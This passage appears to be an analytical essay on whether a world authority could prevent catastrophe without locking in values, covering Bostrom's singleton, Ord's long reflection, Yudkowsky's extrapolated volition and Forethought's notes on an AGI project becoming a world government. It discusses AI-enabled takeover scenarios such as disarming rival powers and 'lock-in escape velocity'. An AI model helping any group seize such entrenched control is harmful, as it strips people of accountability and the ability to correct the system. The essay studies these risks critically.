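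This is a good objection to giving a central authority broad control over culture, but it doesn't answer Bostrom, because competition might still lead to a single, worthless set of values, even if it took longer. Hanson's view is more attractive to people who would accept whatever values won, or who expect a central authority to choose worse values.

### Why people with decent values might act first

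Hanson suspects that many people want to limit competition because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose. The most serious argument for early lock-in rests on this fear. Someone who values freedom and kindness may think these ideals are unusually influential today, for reasons that may not last. Machines could remove the economic need for free and educated workers. A frightened population could turn against outsiders, and a single ruthless group could take control of the most powerful AI. If decent people hold back, they may only be letting someone worse make the choice.

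The argument doesn't require present values to be perfect. In the example at the start of this section, locking in a future worth 60 is better than leaving values open if decline is more likely than improvement. Locking in values is even more attractive to someone who fears a permanent tyranny much worse than extinction.

But people who expect later values to be worse may only be noticing that they will be different. A slave owner in 1750 who could foresee the next two centuries would have seen the defeat of values he considered decent and natural. Almost any generation can predict that its descendants will disagree with it, so that prediction alone can't justify a lock-in. People also need a reason to think the change will be for the worse. If a demagogue is spreading lies about a minority, or competition is eliminating conscious beings, they can object to the cause of the change as well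 as the result. Their fear looks much less reasonable if later people change their minds because they have learned that chickens feel pain.

The argument is also available to everyone, including people with terrible values. Suppose ten equally powerful factions each think that locking in their own values would make the future worth 100, that a rival's values would make it worth 10, and that an open future in which they trade with one another would be worth 50. If they all try to take control and each has an equal chance, every faction can expect

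0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 19

The factions would all prefer to hold back and get 50. But if one of them thought it had a better than 44% chance of winning, it would do better to try to win while the others held back. Once a rival was about to succeed, even a small chance of stopping it and winning would be worth taking. The factions would be in an arms race, which is one of the problems a singleton is supposed to solve, and any war it caused would lower the value for all of them.

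Forethought considers a similar argument for individuals. If nobody else will ever come to share your values, the best way to promote them may be to seek as much power as you can. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that this would achieve very little. Someone with a billionth of the world's power might increase it a hundredfold over a lifetime, but the future would still have only a tiny fraction of the value it would have if that person controlled everything. If very different minds would converge on the same values after reflection, people could do more good by helping humanity to survive and reflect well. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people should mostly act as if this convergence would happen, because they could achieve more if it did.

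Their reply works for ordinary people, but they make an exception for anyone who could multiply their own power enormously. The leader of a country or company far ahead in AI might be able to go from a tenth of the world's power to nearly all of it. Such a leader would have the strongest motive to lock in their values early and the best chance of succeeding, whether or not those values were good.

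## Can a world authority protect survival and leave values open?

Some designs for a world authority would give it the power to prevent catastrophes but not to decide what the future is for. If one of them worked, humanity could protect itself without locking in its values.

### An authority that only keeps the peace

The simplest design is Bostrom's barely noticeable singleton, a machine that enforces basic security and little else. He argues that it needn't share the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and a tendency to expand their own powers. It might even encourage diversity, but only if that helped it achieve its goals.

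Even the narrow task of protecting survival could require the machine to monitor every laboratory and army. Only its goals would then keep it from using that surveillance for other purposes.

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, describes an institution that resists all changes to its goals except endorsed ones. A vote could change the goals, but a coup or gradual drift could not. The values it preserved could include a ban on weapons of mass destruction and a rule that civilisation must always make its decisions democratically. If it preserved only these two, voters would decide almost everything else.

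The designers would still have to say which changes count as endorsed. If the institution accepts the result of every vote, a party could win one election and abolish future ones. If it accepts only votes that follow a fair debate, it needs a definition of fairness, and whoever writes that definition will greatly influence the results. Moral reflection is even harder to build in because it doesn't produce votes that can be counted.

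Values might also become fixed under a minimal singleton, which would not interfere with them even to prevent this. Finnveden and colleagues think values could stabilise by default once there are no new technologies to discover, people no longer die, and anyone can easily give an AI system any goal.

### Safety first, then a long reflection

Ord's *The Precipice* proposes three stages for humanity, and Robin Hanson quotes the proposal at length in his critical blog post *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*. Humanity would first reach existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. It would then spend a long time working out what it wants, and would set about achieving its potential only after this long reflection. Before taking any bold step that might be irreversible, such as redesigning human biology, people would need to be confident about the broad shape of their goals,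 though they wouldn't need to settle every moral question.

Ord wants to centralise some risk management, but he worries that a world government resembling one big country could lead to global totalitarianism or lock in bad values. He guesses that it would be safer to have only enough binding international rules to stop people in one or two countries from endangering everyone. The authority in charge during the reflection would therefore be something like Bostrom's minimal singleton, or a treaty system that fell slightly short of one.

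Ord has suggested that the reflection might take centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested a million years. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes another description by MacAskill, in which 10 billion people debate for 10,000 years, a tiny part of a future lasting billions of years. But the delay does little harm only if the wait is extremely safe. At Ord's estimate of natural risk, the chance of extinction during a million-year reflection would be 63%, even if people never endangered one another.

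Hanson thinks the plan would also need far more control than Ord admits. Many small local choices pushing in the same direction can change a society so deeply within a few decades that the change would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take much more coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson says it really would deserve the name "world government". Felix Stocker, another critic whom he quotes, expects it would require authoritarian institutions to stop people from acting in their own interests.

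In the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one reader replied that a long reflection could allow many changes that are hard to reverse, as long as it ruled out those that are impossible to reverse even in principle. Hanson answered that reversibility depends on how much effort and resources one is willing to use. With enough of both, perhaps nothing is irreversible except total extinction.

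Another reader gave the example of ageing. Governments would have to fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding, for thousands of years, any treatment that let people live past 120. Almost everyone would have a selfish reason to break that rule, and enforcing it would cause deaths. A ban on launching ships to other stars would be much easier to enforce, because launches are hard to hide and few people would mind going without them. A long reflection with a short list of forbidden steps therefore seems feasible, but it would have to let some important changes happen before anyone had finished thinking about them.

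The reflection might also never end. Hanson expects people to get used to a static world of debate and come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could keep it going. If 20 groups each had a veto and an independent 90% chance of being ready to move on, the chance that all of them would agree would be only 12%. A reflection that went on forever would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently.

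*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that the pause could make people worse at thinking. In war and commerce, groups suffer for misunderstanding the world, but in a protected society ideas might spread merely because they are fun to believe or useful for shaming doubters. Without economic growth, one person's gain would be another's loss, so people would use moral arguments to win resources. The essay offers little evidence for this beyond Japan's centuries of isolation and a contrast between universities and businesses. Buchanan and Powell's account of moral progress also counts against it, since it predicts that people will think better about outsiders when they feel safe.

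The essay's more precise objection is that two of MacAskill's safeguards conflict. He wants fairly free migration, because people's choices about where to live are evidence of which societies are better. But he also proposes limiting the populations of countries that are powerful enough. The United States might already meet that condition, and the limit would then stop people from moving to one of the places they most want to live.

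### Reflection built into the machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted a superintelligent AI to do much of the reflecting. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but in another sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting Fred's volition. Extrapolating it means working out what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster and were more like the person he wished to be. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but also wants to become someone who hates nobody, his extrapolated volition does not include killing Steve.

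The AI would do this for everyone alive, accounting for how people would influence one another as they learned, and it would act where their extrapolated wishes agreed. The strength of a wish would count as well as the number of people who shared it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. The AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake we have. Where humanity's future choices were unpredictable, it would leave the options open. If it couldn't make sense of people's wishes at all, it would call a programmer or shut down.

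Yudkowsky's most important safeguard is that this procedure is only a starting point. Its main task is to find out what people would want to replace it with, which might be a different AI, a legislature or nothing. He feared that the first programmers would build in a moral mistake as serious as slavery, and he complained that other proposals had no way to recover if their authors were wrong.

While writing the essay, he changed his mind about part of the plan because the programmers' first attempt might be too hard to escape if replacing the original rules required broad agreement. He decided that a side that won clearly enough should be able to rewrite the rules completely, without a compromise. This makes it easier to correct bad original rules, but it also increases the risk of losing good ones.

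The programmers would still choose whose minds to include and how to extrapolate them. These choices could decide the outcome if people who reflect in slightly different ways end up with very different values. Yudkowsky accepts that the starting conditions would have a large effect.

Yudkowsky says no politician should claim to be following Fred's volition if Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence, which could predict Fred far better than any politician could. But Fred would have no way to check the prediction.

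### Aiming for a good place to start from

MacAskill now prefers a broader goal than the long reflection. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) uses that word for a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Just as people lost in the wilderness should climb to higher ground even before they know where to go, a society can acquire things useful for almost any goal, such as wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. MacAskill's provisional list also includes keeping many futures possible and arranging debate so that better arguments win in the long run.

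He contrasts this with designing a perfect society, which people have always done badly, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks the second approach will fail during the development of superintelligence, when many huge problems will arrive together and somebody will have to decide which come first.

The forum version of the essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), defines a viatopia more precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed "best feasible" outcome, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. This definition doesn't require openness. The singleton with fixed values scored 59.4 in the earlier comparison of three arrangements, where the best future was worth 100, so it would count as a viatopia even though it could never come close to the best future. MacAskill would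 probably reply that freezing present values would lead to a future worth far less than 60.

One reader, David Mathers, asked why people who are so bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. The comparison with higher ground partly answers this, since it is easier to agree that extinction is bad than to agree on an ideal society. But Mathers also noticed that the essay doesn't mention the concentration of power or wealth, which people will find harder to agree about. Another reader, Wei Dai, doubted that better arguments would win. People disagree about which arguments are better, and they often adopt moral views to gain status but are unwilling to admit it.

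In a footnote, MacAskill suggests that superintelligent AI could do so much thinking that reflection might take little calendar time. Less would then be lost by delaying, and Hanson's objection about controlling society for centuries would be weaker. Relying on AI for this reflection would also give more influence to whoever designed the AI systems.

Cotton-Barratt's *Beyond Maxipok* (2024) proposes a similar target, good reflective governance. It argues that avoiding existential catastrophe is necessary but not sufficient for a great future, and that if humanity reaches such a future, a good process of reflection will almost certainly have guided it there. It therefore recommends trying to put the world in a position to begin that process. But nobody yet understands what the process requires, so Cotton-Barratt thinks it is too early to commit to a particular version. This is a sensible reason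 not to build Yudkowsky's machine yet, but it offers little help to someone who has to write the rules of a world authority now.

### If the first AGI project became the government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the first organisation to build AGI could become a world government without planning to. It would have to decide whose instructions its AI should follow, and the obvious answer is its own governing board. If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the organisation might be able to disarm every other power and prevent anyone from catching up. For a time, the board would decide what happened to the world, including whether to hand power back.

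MacAskill and Hadshar think this possibility strengthens the case for putting a coalition of democratic governments in charge of the project. A company's boss might ignore the board once the AI was powerful enough, and a single government might turn authoritarian with nobody to oppose it. They hold these views weakly and consider only what this scenario implies, not what would be best overall.

They prefer a coalition of democracies to a democracy of the whole world, partly because the United States would be unlikely to accept the latter. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. And they argue that moral diversity increases far more when representation expands from one ruler to 100 million people than when it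 expands from hundreds of millions to 8 billion. But the number of people is a poor measure of diversity, because hundreds of millions of people in similar countries may have the same blind spots.

Each country would have a fixed share of the votes. If votes depended on population, a country could seize control by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. Fixed shares prevent this but can become unfair. Suppose two countries start with 100 million people and equal votes, and one grows to 900 million for innocent reasons. Each of its citizens then has one ninth as much influence as a citizen of the other country.

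The coalition would also promise to share the benefits of AGI with countries outside it and respect their sovereignty, because frightened outsiders might steal the technology or attack the project. This promise protects diversity, but if a single unmonitored country could endanger everyone, as Bostrom fears, the coalition would have to break it or accept the danger.

### Authority with an expiry date

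MacAskill and Hadshar want the project's first constitution to be explicitly temporary, since people could design a better one later with the help of advanced AI. Forethought suggests extending the idea to all major new laws and institutions, which would lapse after, say, 20 years unless people renewed them. The limit could also depend on how much computation had taken place. If AI systems thought a thousand times faster than people, 20 calendar years would give them 20,000 years of thought in which to entrench themselves.

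In a letter to James Madison, Thomas Jefferson made the more radical argument that the earth belongs to the living, so every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. Enforcing one for longer, he wrote, is "an act of force and not of right".

Forethought's modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, with negotiations for permanent ones starting after five years and the permanent agreements taking effect four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But no member could have used Intelsat to conquer the others, so its leaders had much less to gain by refusing to renegotiate.

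Dissolving a world authority would also be dangerous while small groups could still make bioweapons, so its leaders would have a respectable reason to ask for another term as long as that danger remained. Suppose that in each term they have a 5% chance of making the authority permanent. In the earlier comparison, the temporary authority was better than a singleton with fixed values only if its chance of becoming permanent was below about 24%. It could therefore serve five terms, for a total chance of 23%, but a sixth would raise the total to 26%. If each term lasted 20 years, the authority would have a century to remove the danger.

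### Ten years, then twenty, then forty

Even that calculation may be too optimistic, because it assumes the leaders don't get better at keeping power. A dictator who was secure for ten years could use that time to gain another twenty, then use those twenty to gain forty, and so on. Forethought calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could come long before anyone had the technology to hold power indefinitely.

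Suppose the government's first term is ten years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and the government has a 95% chance of surviving each term. It would then have a 42% chance of surviving 17 terms, which is 1.3 million years. If every term were ten years long, with the same 95% chance, it would have a 0.6% chance of lasting a thousand years.

The authority's aims could also expand. MacAskill suggests that a group might at first secure only its own position and later fix particular laws, or that the whole world might agree to a few minimal moral norms that led step by step to a much fuller lock-in. This threatens the minimal singleton, since each extension of its powers could look small and reasonable. Even leaders who sincerely believe in democracy may think it reckless to let their powers lapse and risk a fascist takeover.

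Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which allowed Hitler's government to make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By then Hitler controlled the parliament, which renewed the act in 1937 and 1939, and in 1943 he extended it himself by decree. The time limit failed because the act gave Hitler the means to take control of the people who could have enforced it.

A better design would leave renewal to people whom the authority couldn't appoint, pay or arrest, and would give them some independent force. Under a singleton, it is hard to see where that force would come from. If it were strong enough to remove the authority, the authority would no longer be supreme, and the world might return to rival powers. The alternative is to build the time limit into the authority's own machines, so that they stop obeying its leaders on a set date.

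### Locking in the right to change

Machines that enforced a time limit on a world authority would have to be beyond anyone's control, or the leaders would change the date. Preventing one lock-in therefore requires another. If a further rule protects the time limit, something has to protect that rule too, and so on until some rule or group of people has final authority.

Countries have faced a milder version of this problem in writing their constitutions. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. Germans can elect almost any government, but they can't lawfully vote to abolish elections. The Basic Law does allow the German people to replace it by freely adopting a new constitution, so even these protections need not be permanent.

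An unamendable clause can also preserve an old bargain that hardly anyone would choose today. Under the American constitution, no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, so California has the same number of senators as Wyoming despite having more than 60 times as many people. Fixed voting shares in an AGI project could produce similar unfairness.

Another clause in the US Constitution was protected from amendment for a limited time. Until 1808, no amendment could let Congress ban the import of slaves. The protection was indefensible, but because it was temporary, Congress could ban the imports as soon as it expired, and did so from January 1, 1808.

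Other clauses have failed to bind anyone. The Honduran constitution banned presidents from serving a second term and prohibited amending the ban. In 2015 the country's supreme court set the ban aside, and the president won re-election in 2017. A constitution enforced by AGI would be much harder to evade. Such enforcement would have kept the Honduran president from a second term, but it would also have stopped anyone from later reinterpreting the Corwin Amendment's permanent guarantee of slavery.

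Every design has to lock something in, but some exclude fewer futures than others. A rule that elections must continue excludes some futures, including any in which people would have found a better way to decide things, but far fewer than a rule about who must win. The most sensible design therefore entrenches only a few rules about how change happens, and allows even those to be changed through a slow and difficult procedure. This leaves some risk of capture, which the designers would have to weigh against the risk that their own rules were wrong.

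### AI systems that refuse to help

AI developers have begun to write rules that might protect openness without a world authority. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude notes that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed the cooperation of many others, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI could make that cooperation unnecessary, so Anthropic wants Claude to refuse as those people could, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things the constitution absolutely prohibits.

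Under the document, Claude should judge legitimacy by whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. A world authority that democracies created by treaty might pass this test, but a secret coup would not. The document also calls for caution about giving AI systems high-stakes power that people could not take back, and says Anthropic wants to avoid such decisions for now wherever possible. This counts against having AI systems enforce a world constitution, at least at present.

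Such refusals could make a singleton harder to create by force, but they would do little to stop a bioweapons attack by people who used other tools. The absolute prohibitions limit what Claude does and don't require it to prevent others from doing the same things. Someone planning a coup could also use a model with different rules. Anthropic expects to keep revising the constitution, and it decides what the next version will say.
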